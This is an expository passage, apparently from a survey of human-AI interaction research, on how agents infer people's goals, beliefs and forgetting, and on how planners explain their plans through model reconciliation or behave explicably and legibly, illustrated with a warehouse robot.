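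### Allowing for what she doesn't know

She might also want to save time but take the long route because she thinks the corridor is blocked. The robot can add this hypothesis by splitting "time" according to whether she believes the corridor is blocked. In the table, it assigns a 5% probability to her caring about time and wrongly believing this, and assumes that she would then almost certainly avoid the corridor.

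| Hypothesis | Before her choice | After it, if $\beta=0.5$ | After it, if $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about safety | 50% | 81% | 91% |
| Cares about time, thinks the corridor is open | 45% | 10% | 0.03% |
| Cares about time, thinks the corridor is blocked | 5% | 9% | 9% |

At $\beta=2$, adding a possibility that seemed unlikely at the start lowers the probability of "safety" from 99.97% to 91%. The robot was nearly certain before partly because its list of possibilities left this one out.

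Pöppel and Kopp's experiment shows how much this matters. They recruited 122 people online, who steered a figure through six small mazes and completed 687 walks. When people could see the whole maze and its only exit, over 83% of walks were within 20% of the shortest possible length. In another condition, people had to find the exit of a given colour among four, and each exit's colour was hidden until the figure had a clear line of sight to it. Fewer than 8% of those walks came that close to the shortest path. When people could see only three squares around the figure, about 32% of walks did.

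Pöppel and Kopp tested several observers by having each one predict people's next moves in mazes. They scored each observer by adding up $-\log P(a)$ over the moves $a$ that a person made, so a lower score means better predictions. When the colours were hidden, an observer that assumed people could see everything would have to conclude that they had become much worse at mazes. It scored 75.4 on average, while an observer that allowed for people not knowing the colours scored 50.9.

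### The agent's own limits

An agent can't consider every belief a person might hold, because the number quickly becomes too large. A maze of 13 by 20 squares has about $10^{78}$ possible arrangements of walls. Even the most thorough observer in Pöppel and Kopp's study therefore considered only two possibilities about the walls, that the person knew the layout or that she assumed every square she hadn't seen was free. With four possible goals and 24 arrangements of the exits, that still left 192 combinations.

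This thorough observer was slow and not very accurate. With the whole maze visible, it scored 29.1, which was worse than the 13.8 scored by the observer that assumed full knowledge. It couldn't make confident predictions because almost any move fitted some of the many combinations still possible.

Pöppel and Kopp's alternative, satisficing mentalizing, borrows Simon's idea of satisficing. It infers what is in someone's mind, which psychologists call *mentalizing*, well enough for the situation and with a reasonable amount of computation. Their program starts with the simplest assumption, that the person knows whatever the observer knows. It keeps a running total of surprise, again measured by $-\log P(a)$. When the total passes a threshold, the program checks which of three simple observers best explains the person's moves so far, switches to that one, and raises the threshold by 50% so that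 it doesn't repeat the check too often.

Across all the walks, the switching program scored 34.2 and the thorough observer 43.7, and the thorough observer took about thirteen times as long. The program's advantage in score is uncertain, because scores varied enormously between walks and the two were practically tied when the colours were hidden (48.8 and 48.9). Pöppel and Kopp also note that the program's total equals that of whichever simple observer it ends up using, so it seems to get credit for the early moves as if it had made the right assumption from the start. The study scored predictions of moves, on the reasoning that good predictions require a reasonably accurate picture of the person's state of mind, and didn't directly check what people believed.

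The warehouse robot could work the same way. It would assume that the supervisor knows about everything on its map until her orders became too surprising. But it would need a much lower threshold than the 20 that Pöppel and Kopp use for walks of dozens of moves. A choice with a probability of 12% adds only about 2.1 to the total, so the supervisor would have to make ten such choices before the robot reconsidered.

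### Inferring how well someone remembers

Forgetting also affects how people act. The maze walker in Zhu and colleagues' example from the last section has to remember an object to know which arm of the maze to take, and $\theta$ is the rate at which she forgets her sightings of it. Zhu and colleagues also asked whether an agent could estimate $\theta$ by watching her.

The agent first needs a model of what she believes. A person with a perfect memory can update her last belief whenever she sees something new. A forgetful person can't do that, because her last belief may rest on a sighting she no longer remembers. In this model, she works out her belief afresh at every step from what remains:

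$$\tilde b_t(s)=P(s_t=s\mid\tilde o_{1:t},\tilde a_{1:t-1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the true situation at step $t$, and $\tilde o$ and $\tilde a$ are her memories of what she has seen and done. Suppose she saw a ball. While at least one sighting survives, she is sure which arm to take. When the last one disappears, she is back where she started, with no idea which arm is right.

The agent can see the maze, everything she sees, and her moves. It can't see her memory, so it has to estimate her present memories along with $\theta$. The number of possible memories grows too fast for an exact calculation. Zhu and colleagues use a *particle filter*, which keeps a manageable sample of guesses and reweights them as evidence comes in. For each of eleven values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1, the agent keeps a set of guesses about what she remembers. After every move, it does the following:

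1. It simulates one step of forgetting in each guess.
2. It works out what she would believe if that guess were right.
3. It looks up how likely someone with that belief and that $\theta$ would be to make the move she made.
4. It gives more weight to the guesses that made her move likely.

The probability of each value of $\theta$ is the total weight of its guesses.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 100 steps of behaviour for each true value of $\theta$. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, which is two or three trips through the maze. The average error had fallen by 90% at step 45 and by 95% at step 78, and finished below 0.01. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the agent took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because the two values produce similar moves. More random behaviour made inference harder, and they report that in their noisiest setting the estimates converged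 more slowly and ended with a larger error.

The simulated people followed exactly the model that the agent used to interpret them, and the true $\theta$ was always on the agent's list. So the experiment shows that this kind of behaviour is enough to recover the rate of forgetting if the model of forgetting is right. With a real person, the filter would still settle on some value of $\theta$, but that value might be a poor measure of her memory.

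Zhu and colleagues then built an assistant that uses the estimate and knows where the goal is. At each step it can stay silent, remind the person of something she saw, or tell her which way to go. Giving directions carries a larger penalty than giving a reminder. The assistant learned to stay silent when $\theta$ was 0.3 or lower. For $\theta$ between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and some directions, mostly just before she had to choose an arm. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on directions, because she would probably forget a reminder at once.

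The distinction would be useful in the warehouse, where the robot could either remind the supervisor that the pallet is still there or recommend the long route. But the assistant's good results depend on the simulation's assumptions that the person believes every reminder and that she follows a direction whenever she is uncertain enough.

### Learning about someone while helping her

An assistant can start helping before it finishes its inference, because it can also learn from how the person responds. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies "centaurs", pairs of a person and an AI agent that act as a single decision-maker. The agent proposes an action, and the person either lets it go ahead or makes some effort to override it with her own.

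She compares two values. One is $V$, the value she expects if she acts as she thinks best. The other is $Q(a)$, the value she expects if she accepts the agent's action $a$ now and everything goes her way afterwards. She overrides when

$$V-Q(a)>c,$$

where $c$ is the effort of overriding, in the same units. Çelikok and colleagues call her "machine-optimistic" because she assumes that the agent will agree with her from the next step on. If the warehouse robot proposes the long route to a supervisor who thinks the corridor is open, she expects to lose four minutes, so she overrides if it is worth less than four minutes to her to be left in peace. If she lets the proposal pass, the robot can't tell whether she agrees with it or is too busy to object.

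At the start, the agent knows neither $c$ nor the person's bias. Çelikok and colleagues show that this makes its task a *Bayes-adaptive POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the planner can't see the full state of the world and has to act on probabilities. The Bayes-adaptive version also treats unknown parameters as part of the hidden state, here including the person's bias and the effort of overriding. To plan well, the agent therefore has to consider what it would learn about the person from each proposal, and existing planning algorithms can search for a plan that does this.

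Çelikok and colleagues first simulate a person who wants to eat at a vegan restaurant, but the shortest way there passes a doughnut shop, and she gives in when she gets close. They model this with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward $t$ steps away by $1+\gamma t$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, a doughnut is worth 6, and the vegan meal is worth 10 but is three steps farther on. Ten steps before the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6/11, or 0.55, and the meal 10/14, or 0.71, so she plans on the meal. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal 10/4, or 2.5, so she chooses the doughnut.

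An agent driving her car could take the shortest route or a detour that was two steps longer but avoided the temptation. When overriding the agent took little effort ($c$ of 0.2 or less in the simulation's units), she always took the wheel and stopped for a doughnut. When it took a lot (0.4 or more), the agent could drive straight past. In between, the agent tried the shortest route in the first few runs and she overrode it. It learned from this and switched to the detour, which she accepted because saving two steps wasn't worth the effort of overriding.

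In a second simulation, the person gathers food on a grid and rebuilds a shelter when it collapses. Moves fail 10% of the time, but she thinks straight moves fail 55% of the time and diagonal moves always fail. The agent worked out her beliefs within about ten steps. Together they did better than she would have done alone or with an agent that ignored her beliefs and that she kept overriding.

Çelikok and colleagues also reversed the roles, so that the person was right about the moves and the agent was wrong. The agent ended up doing about as well as she did. It learned her view of the task, and followed that view because it was penalized each time she stepped in. Çelikok and colleagues describe this as the person teaching the agent through her overrides, but the same mechanism would lead the agent to accommodate a stubborn supervisor who was mistaken.

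These simulations leave out a difficulty that Çelikok and colleagues call the belief alignment problem. For example, a rover has to collect good rocks and can test them from a distance. The agent knows that the sensor is accurate, but the person thinks it is poor. Suppose the sensor is right 95% of the time, but she thinks it is right only 55% of the time. After one good reading, the agent is 95% sure that the rock is good and she is 55% sure, so she may not let the rover pick it up. To make her 90% sure by measurement alone, the agent needs eleven good readings in a row, and in that time it might have driven to the rock. The agent cannot tell her that the sensor is better than she thinks, because in this framework it can only act.

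### Odd goals or poor reasoning

Someone who sets out for a vegan restaurant and stops for a doughnut may have a weak will, or she may have changed her mind and enjoyed it. The agent couldn't tell which just by watching her. In the doughnut example, Çelikok and colleagues assume that she has asked for help with eating healthily and regrets the doughnut. Without this assumption, the agent would have to decide for itself which of her choices was the mistake.

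Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove in general that a person's policy doesn't determine both her goals and her way of turning them into choices. An agent that knows neither can't work them out from the policy alone, because many different combinations produce the same behaviour.

The Boltzmann formula illustrates this because it depends only on the product of $\beta$ and $U$, and $(-\beta)\times(-U)=\beta\times U$. A supervisor who wants speed and usually picks the route that serves that goal behaves exactly like one who wants delay and usually picks the route that doesn't. A robot should take the short route for the first supervisor and the long route for the second. A third supervisor might have no preference and take the short route 88% of the time from habit.

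In ordinary inverse planning, an agent can often resolve an ambiguity by watching the person in new situations. That doesn't help here, because reversing both signs leaves her choices the same in any building. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that a reasonable preference for simplicity doesn't rule out all the false combinations, and some that remain would lead the agent to serve her very badly. In the example, describing the second supervisor takes only two more minus signs than describing the first.

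Nobody would suppose that a warehouse supervisor wants delay, because people bring their own assumptions about what others want and how they fail. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs some simple assumptions of this kind, which they call normative, and that it can't derive them from observation alone. One is that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that the supervisor tends to choose what she thinks is better. This rules out the second supervisor but not the third. The methods in this section all build in such assumptions, and Hong and Bhatia's result on small errors suggests that these needn't be exact to be useful.

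The robot can also study the supervisor's mistakes on a task where it already knows her goal. Suppose she earns a bonus for every minute saved but still takes the longer of two open routes 12% of the time when it adds four minutes. The robot can infer that her $\beta$ is about 0.5 per minute and use that figure when her goal is unclear. Zhu and colleagues use the same idea when they tell the agent what the maze walker wants and let it infer only how much she forgets. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because someone has to assume that the supervisor really wants the bonus and that she reasons equally well on both tasks. Those assumptions are easier to defend than a guess about all her goals at once, though her choices in a quiet test session may be a poor guide to her choices during a rush.

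The agent can also ask her. It still needs assumptions to interpret her answer, which is another action, but an answer can be far more informative than a route. Suppose she has taken the long route once, the robot asks what matters to her, and she says "time". If the robot assumes that people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time, her reply divides the odds on safety by 19. At $\beta=0.5$, the probability of "safety" drops from 88% to 28%. At $\beta=2$, it drops only from 99.97% to 99.4%, so a robot that overrates the reliability of her choices will still believe that she cares about safety after she has told it otherwise.

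Asking a person what she wants also has limits. She may choose her answer to teach the robot something rather than just to report a preference. And if she cares about noise, but noise isn't on the robot's list of things she might care about, the robot can't represent her answer.

### What language models assume about people

An agent built on a language model can skip the explicit calculation and ask the model what someone probably wants. The assumptions about human reasoning are then implicit in what the model learned in training. As the first section reported, Liu and colleagues found that language models from 2024 predicted much more rational choices between gambles than people actually make. Such a model resembles the robot that sets $\beta$ too high, and an agent that relies on it will tend to mistake a person's slip for a preference.

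Studies of newer models have mostly looked instead at how the models themselves choose. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering choose more rationally than models that don't, and that without special instructions they consistently maximise expected gains. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares the risky choices of reasoning and conversational models. It finds systematic differences from human behaviour and advises caution in using either kind to stand in for people.

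In the largest of these comparisons, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat, for example by mentioning a recent reward, and others presented it as routine. People are more willing to pay for quality when they think of a purchase as a treat. All twelve models shifted in the same direction, and on average they chose the premium product more than twice as often with a treat prompt as with a routine one.

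Sun and colleagues use a theory that explains the shift in people as a change of attention, in which quality counts for more and price for less. They could check for this in ten of the models by varying prices and quality slightly. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes. So a language model can respond to a situation as a person would and still be a poor guide to what that person would do if the price rose. However, this comparison relies on a theory of human choice and is only as accurate as that theory.

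Asking a model to play the part of a person doesn't remove the gap. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models, including older ones such as GPT-4, take the place of participants in published business experiments. On average, the models' decisions were closer to the ideal than people's. One experiment measured how strongly participants reacted to the latest figures when they forecast demand from past sales. When demand was stable, the ideal reaction was 0 and people's was 0.59. When it was unstable, the ideal was 0.94 and people's was 0.89. The models reacted less than people in both cases, which brought them closer to the ideal when demand was stable and took them farther from it when demand was unstable. Making everyone a little less rational would therefore be too simple a way to correct a model's picture of people.

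None of these newer studies repeats the most important test for inverse planning, in which a model must infer what a person wants from her choice. Until someone runs that test on current models, a cautious designer could use the language model to suggest hypotheses, such as a blocked corridor or a worry about safety, and weigh them with an explicit choice model whose $\beta$ comes from data on real people.

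## Explaining a plan by correcting the person's model, or changing the plan to fit it

An agent that can estimate what a person believes can predict which of its plans will puzzle her. For example, if the supervisor hasn't heard about the pallet, the warehouse robot can predict that she will expect it to use the corridor. It can then tell her about the pallet, or choose a plan that makes sense given what she already believes.

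### Correcting the person's model

Chakraborti and colleagues turned correcting the person's model into a search problem. A *planning model* lists the initial facts, the goal, and the available actions, including what each action requires, changes and costs. $C(\pi,\mathcal{M})$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $\mathcal{M}$, and it is infinite if the plan would fail in that model. $C^*_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the lowest cost of any plan in $\mathcal{M}$.

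The agent has something to explain when its plan $\pi^*$ is the best one in its own model but not in the person's model of it:

$$C(\pi^*,\mathcal{M}^R)=C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R},\qquad C(\pi^*,\mathcal{M}^R_h)>C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R_h}.$$

If the best plan is the fastest one, the robot's best plan is the long route, which takes 14 minutes. The long route also takes 14 minutes in the supervisor's model, but the best plan in that model takes 10.

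In *model reconciliation*, the agent looks for a set of corrections that turns her model into a new one, $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$, in which its plan is the best available:

$$C(\pi^*,\widehat{\mathcal{M}})=C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}.$$

Each correction adds or removes one elementary statement, such as "the corridor is clear", and must bring the person's model closer to the agent's, because otherwise the search for corrections could produce lies.

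Suppose the two models of the warehouse differ in four ways:

| The supervisor's model | The robot's model |
|---|---|
| The corridor is clear | A pallet blocks the corridor |
| The gate to the yard is locked | The gate is open |
| The robot can climb the ramp in the yard | The ramp is too steep for it |
| The charging dock is by the door | The dock is at the far wall |

The robot could tell her about all four differences, but "the corridor is blocked" is enough. A route through the yard would take 12 minutes if the robot could use it, but she believes the gate is locked, so the long route is now the best one left in her model. Chakraborti and colleagues call the smallest set of corrections that achieves this a *minimally complete explanation*.

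An explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. If a driver mentions that the yard gate is open, she will think the robot could save two minutes by going that way, and the long route will look like a mistake again. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest one that still works whatever other differences between her model and the robot's she learns about later. In this case, the robot has to tell her that the corridor is blocked and that the ramp is too steep, but it doesn't have to mention the gate or the dock.

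Chakraborti and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent has the person's model. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) instead defines the problem using the agent's approximation of that model, written $\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^R_h$ here. If the agent is unsure which model the person has, it can look for a *conformant explanation*, which works in every model the person might have. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the supervisor knows that the gate is open. Telling her about the corridor is enough if she doesn't know, but not if she does, so a conformant explanation also includes the ramp.

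*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that people who use an assistive robot can't be expected to spell out everything they believe. Its method uses a language model to predict, from the user's question and the robot's data, where the user's understanding differs from the robot's. This avoids having to write down a model of the user, but the explanation can only be as accurate as the language model's prediction.

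### Searching through models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. After each change, it computes the best plan in the new model and checks whether the agent's plan is as good. It first tries corrections about actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the person expects, so the warehouse robot would try the correction about the corridor before the one about the charging dock.

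To find a monotonic explanation, the program searches in the opposite direction, starting from the agent's own model and putting the person's errors back in. It looks for the largest set of errors that the person could keep, in any combination, without another plan looking better than the agent's. The supervisor can stay wrong about the gate and the dock, so the explanation only corrects her other two errors.

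Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems and simulated the person's model by deleting random parts of the action descriptions. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the two models, the minimally complete explanations contained two or three corrections and the monotonic ones contained three to five. But in delivery problems with five differences, even the minimally complete explanations contained four or five.

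The search also slows down as the number of differences grows. For one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. A faster version uses simple checks instead of computing the best plan, such as whether every step of the agent's plan contributes something. Its explanations are sometimes incomplete. In two of the delivery problems, it returned three corrections when a complete explanation needed five.

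A plan can have several smallest explanations, and they may not be equally good for the person. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some corrections more than others, even when the corrections are equivalent in theory.

### When the person's model is coarser

Sometimes a person's model is correct but lacks detail. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) gives the example of a Mars rover whose operator expects it to drive straight to a rock and take a sample. The rover returns to the lander first because sampling requires a battery level above 75%, and it can recharge only at the lander. The operator's model doesn't include the battery.

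The rover doesn't know how much the person knows, so it uses a *lattice* of models the person might have. The full model is at the bottom, and each step up removes one kind of fact, such as whether the battery is above 75% or whether the sample store is full. Higher models allow more plans because they contain fewer reasons for a plan to fail.

The operator's question narrows down which model she might have. When she asks why the rover doesn't go straight to the rock, she names the alternative she had in mind, called the *foil*. An answer to "why this rather than that?" is a *contrastive explanation*. She thinks the foil would work, so her model must be one in which it does. The program takes the least detailed of these models and looks for facts that make the foil fail there. Those facts will also be enough for someone who knows more, so the explanation is conformant. Here, the rover has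 to explain only the battery requirement, not the sample store.

If she has several foils in mind, finding the shortest explanation is computationally hard. A faster, greedy method repeatedly adds the fact that refutes the most remaining foils relative to how much explaining it takes. In tests on rover problems with four foils, its explanations averaged 11.4 changes to the person's model and took 49 seconds to find, while the shortest possible explanations averaged 10.9 changes and took 204 seconds. Explaining every missing fact would have required about 193 changes.

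Sreedharan and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a robot that puts away groceries and asks a person to place the sugar jar on a high shelf. A novice who asks why the robot doesn't do it alone learns that the shelf is out of its reach. An expert who suggests gripping the jar near the bottom learns that this would make the robot hit the table. The demonstration did not test whether novices and experts find these answers helpful.

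### What people do with the corrections

Chakraborti and colleagues later ran two studies of model reconciliation with people, using a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a damaged building. In the first, 22 students each explained twelve plans to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's outdated map. Twelve students only had to show that the plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference from the current map. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

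So people can explain this way, but they seem to want to say more. The students agreed more strongly that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many of those not told to be brief added written comments, and some students compared the plan's cost with the cost of alternatives.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander outside the building. For each of twelve maps, they saw the robot's plan and had to decide whether it was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Players who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly. Some explanations showed only that a plan would work, and players generally noticed that these didn't prove it was the best, so they weren't just trusting the robot.

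However, the study had no comparison group that judged the plans without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped. It was also an easy test of whether people can work out the best plan from the facts, because they can often compare routes on a map by eye.

Even so, there were signs that they couldn't always do it. When the robot's plan was already the best one on the player's own map, and so needed no explanation according to the theory, players still asked for one about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues put this down partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to people being imperfect planners.

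### When the facts are not enough

Model reconciliation assumes that a person with the right facts can plan as well as the agent. The three-shelf aisle from the section on decision models shows how this assumption fails. The robot goes west first, which is the fastest order, but a supervisor who looks only one or two stops ahead expects it to start with the nearest shelf.

The person and the robot agree on every distance. The plan is already the best one in both models, so the search returns an empty explanation and she is still puzzled. She could check all six orders for three shelves if she had the time, but eight shelves would have 40,320 orders.

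The same assumption can also make an explanation too long. If the supervisor would never think of sending the robot through the yard, she doesn't need to hear about the ramp.

It would help the supervisor in the aisle to know that nearest first takes 11 minutes and west first takes 9. By the theorem of Guo and colleagues, the result of this calculation is worthless to a perfect reasoner, but the supervisor hasn't worked it out.

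Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the robot allow for people's different abilities by treating several of the best plans, or all plans close to the best, as plans the person might expect. Nearest-first is the second-best order in the aisle, so the robot would include it and could compare it with its own plan.

Starting from the person's foil is easier for her, because she only has to follow one plan to the point where it fails. But the lattice method can't help in the aisle example, because visiting the nearest shelf first takes longer but doesn't fail.

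*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) lets the person test her own idea by adding a constraint. The supervisor could require the robot to visit the nearest shelf first. The planner would then find the best plan that meets this constraint, and she could compare that plan's 11 minutes with the original plan's 9. Sarwar's *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies this approach to systems that combine separate actions with continuously changing quantities, such as a car's speed. Users can ask for a plan that replaces an action, delays it or leaves it out.

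If the planner then finds no plan, the user can't tell whether her idea is impossible or the planner has just failed to find a way. No algorithm can settle this for every problem of this kind. Sarwar's program therefore also tries to prove that no plan exists, within set bounds.

The person still has to think of the right question. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) has the robot offer the alternatives. The robot presents up to three other routes, each chosen because it would improve on the robot's own route in travel time, expected collisions or intrusiveness. The person can then see what the robot's choice gives up and decide whether she agrees.

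A further possibility is to judge an explanation by what a limited listener would do after hearing it. In experiments by Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, 50 people wrote messages to help a partner find treasure on 24 maps. The partner could see only the squares nearby. A program then tested each message on a simulated listener. A language model translated the message into suggestions about which moves to prefer and which places to head for, and a planner followed them with the same restricted view. The message's score was

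$$U=c\,S-a\,R-b\,L,$$

where $S$ is the share of attempts that reached the treasure, $R$ is how often the listener had to reinterpret the message, $L$ is the length of the shortest successful path, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights.

These scores predicted how well real listeners did. People who received a message needed about 8 fewer moves on average than people who didn't. Among those who received one, each step up in the message's score, from low to medium to high, saved nearly 4 moves. Listeners took 25 moves on average when the message included instructions, compared with 34 when it didn't.

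In Zhou and colleagues' study, people explained things to other people, and the listener only had to reach the goal. A supervisor also has to judge the robot's plan. If she learns only that the robot should go west first, she can carry out the plan but can't tell whether it is right.

### Acting as the person expects

An agent can also avoid the need to explain by behaving as the person expects. A plan $\pi$ is *explicable* if it is nearly as good as the best plan in the person's model, so that $C(\pi,\mathcal{M}^R_h)\approx C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R_h}$. The warehouse robot can't do this while the pallet is in the way. But suppose the corridor is open and has a wet floor that the supervisor doesn't know about. The robot has to drive slowly there, so the corridor takes 16 minutes, two more than the long route. Taking the corridor would look sensible to her but waste two minutes, while taking the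 faster long route would make the robot look as if it had gone wrong.

Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, study this choice when the results of actions are uncertain. For example, a drone has to cross an area in a strong wind that its observer doesn't know about. She expects it to fly almost straight to its destination, but the wind may make that impossible. The most efficient path is a wide curve, though a zigzag would look more like what she expects.

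The agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_h).$$

The first term is the agent's expected reward, with $\gamma$ giving less weight to later rewards. In the second, $p$ is the distribution of paths the agent would take, and $p_h$ is the distribution the person expects. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and $\lambda$ sets how much her expectations count. This expression has the same form as the earlier model of habits, with $p_h$ in place of the default policy and $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$.

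When the robot makes a single choice of route and the supervisor sees only which way it goes, the solution is therefore $p(a)\propto p_h(a)\,e^{U(a)/\lambda}$. If she expects the robot to take the corridor 88% of the time, it takes the wet corridor 12% of the time at $\lambda=0.5$, 50% at $\lambda=1$ and 73% at $\lambda=2$.

In practice, the agent doesn't know $p_h$. Gong and Zhang assume that the observer is *noisily rational*, much as in the Boltzmann model. Her expectations depend both on what she thinks actions will do and on what she thinks the agent should value, and it would be hard to learn these separately. Gong and Zhang show that a single learned score $u(s,a)$ can stand in for both. The observer looks at pairs of paths and chooses the one she finds more expected, and the agent fits the score so that

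$$p_h(\tau)\propto e^{\sum_t u(s_t,a_t)}$$

for each path $\tau$. It then adds $\lambda u$ to its own reward, along with terms that favour less predictable outcomes and actions, which come from expanding the divergence. Gong and Zhang tested the method with simulated observers and in a driving study with people. They report that it produced safe driving that participants preferred to that of the systems they compared it with. They acknowledge that noisy rationality may not capture people's biases.

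### Showing an intention by acting

Gong and Zhang's observer already knows where the drone is going. When a person doesn't know an agent's goal, the agent can move in a way that reveals it. Gong and Zhang call this *legible* motion and distinguish it from explicable behaviour. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, illustrate it with a person and an AI agent who have to put out a fire together. They need a hydrant and a fire extinguisher, and they can see each other move but can't talk. The hydrant is closer to the person. An agent that expects her to take the nearest tool goes to the extinguisher, and they take 12 steps to put out the fire. If it heads for the hydrant instead, she can see what it is doing and fetch the extinguisher, and they finish in 9.

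To plan this, the agent needs a model of how she interprets its moves. Yu and colleagues assume that she does inverse planning herself, inferring the agent's goal by comparing its moves with the policy she thinks it would follow for each possible goal. She might assume that it takes the shortest path, or that it moves as imperfectly as a person does. Yu and colleagues learned a policy that imitates people's imperfect moves from 190 online workers playing a navigation game. It predicted 79% of people's moves in new data, while the shortest-path assumption predicted 45%.

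Independent evidence suggests that observers don't reason perfectly about each other. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) compared people's guesses about someone's goal with two models. A full inverse-planning model matched the guesses less well as the task became more complex, while added complexity did not affect how well a model with bounded rationality matched them.

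In Yu and colleagues' next experiment, 300 people watched a player make between four and eight moves and guessed which goal it was heading for. They were right 55–60% of the time when the player moved without trying to reveal its goal, and more than 70% of the time when Yu and colleagues had trained it to make its goal clear to someone who expects imperfect, human-like movement.

In one experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of five AI partners. Both players had to reach matching goals on a grid without colliding, and the person didn't know which goal the AI had chosen. Teams scored highest with the partner that considered the person's beliefs about its intentions. They scored significantly higher than teams whose AI partner used a model of human behaviour but ignored those beliefs.

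The advantage depends on the person paying attention, since a robot that goes out of its way to signal its goal wastes time if its supervisor isn't watching. In simulations with a partner who watched the AI's moves and inferred its goal, the agent that allowed for this inference scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the agent that modelled only behaviour. With a simulated partner who ignored the AI's moves, the first agent scored 0.58 and the second 0.63.

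### Choosing between explaining and conforming

An agent can also combine the two approaches, using a plan that is partly what the person expects and explaining the rest. If each correction costs $\alpha$, in the same units as the plan, the agent looks for the plan and the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ that together minimise

$$C(\pi,\mathcal{M}^R)+\alpha|\mathcal{E}|,$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of corrections needed to make the plan the best one in her model. Chakraborti and colleagues report the following averages from their second study:

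| Plan | Corrections needed | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the robot's model | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 |

If these were three options for the same task, the robot's best plan would have the lowest total when each correction added less than 2. The balanced plan would have the lowest total between 2 and 7.5, and the explicable plan above 7.5. The averages come from different sets of problems, so these thresholds are only an illustration.

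The value of $\alpha$ also depends on the person. In Chakraborti and colleagues' study, some players were much more inclined than others to ask for an explanation when the robot's plan looked wrong on their map, and the players seemed to fall into two groups. An agent would therefore have to learn the right balance for each person. Chakraborti and colleagues also recommend adding to the formula the effort the person spends checking a plan, which isn't zero even when the plan is explicable.

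The choice also depends on how often the situation will recur. An explanation interrupts the supervisor once, but conforming to her expectations loses time on every trip. Suppose interrupting her during an emergency is as bad as losing five minutes. Using the wet corridor loses two minutes a trip, so staying silent is better for one or two trips but worse for three or more. Staying silent also leaves her unaware of the wet floor, so she has no reason to send someone to dry it.

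## Turning an agent's behaviour into an account people can read

Model reconciliation compares planning models, so it requires an agent that has one. Many agents choose their actions in other ways. Some follow a tree of goals and ready-made plans, some run a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements, and some are language models that write out their reasoning. The kind of agent determines what information an explanation can use and how likely the explanation is to give the real reason for an action.

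### Tracing reasons through a goal tree

Belief-desire-intention agents are comparatively easy to explain because their programs already contain goals and beliefs, which people use to explain behaviour. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), people explained what self-driving cars did in short video clips. They often described the car as having goals and beliefs, and their explanations seemed as purposeful as explanations of human drivers.

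*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) generates explanations from a *goal-plan tree*. The agent's main goal is at the top, and each goal branches into smaller goals or actions. At some branches the agent does everything below, and at others it picks one of several options, which can have conditions.

For example, an agent wants coffee. The kitchen has poor coffee that is free, but the agent needs a staff card to get it, either its own or a colleague's. Ann has better coffee in her office, if she is there. A shop sells good coffee, if the agent has money. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen, and someone asks why it fetched the card. The program works up the tree from that action and collects three kinds of reason:

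- *Desires* are the goals that the action serves. The agent wants kitchen coffee.
- *Beliefs* are the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative. The agent has its own card, a staff card is available, and Ann is not in her office.
- *Valuings* are preferences between options that were open. The agent prefers its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

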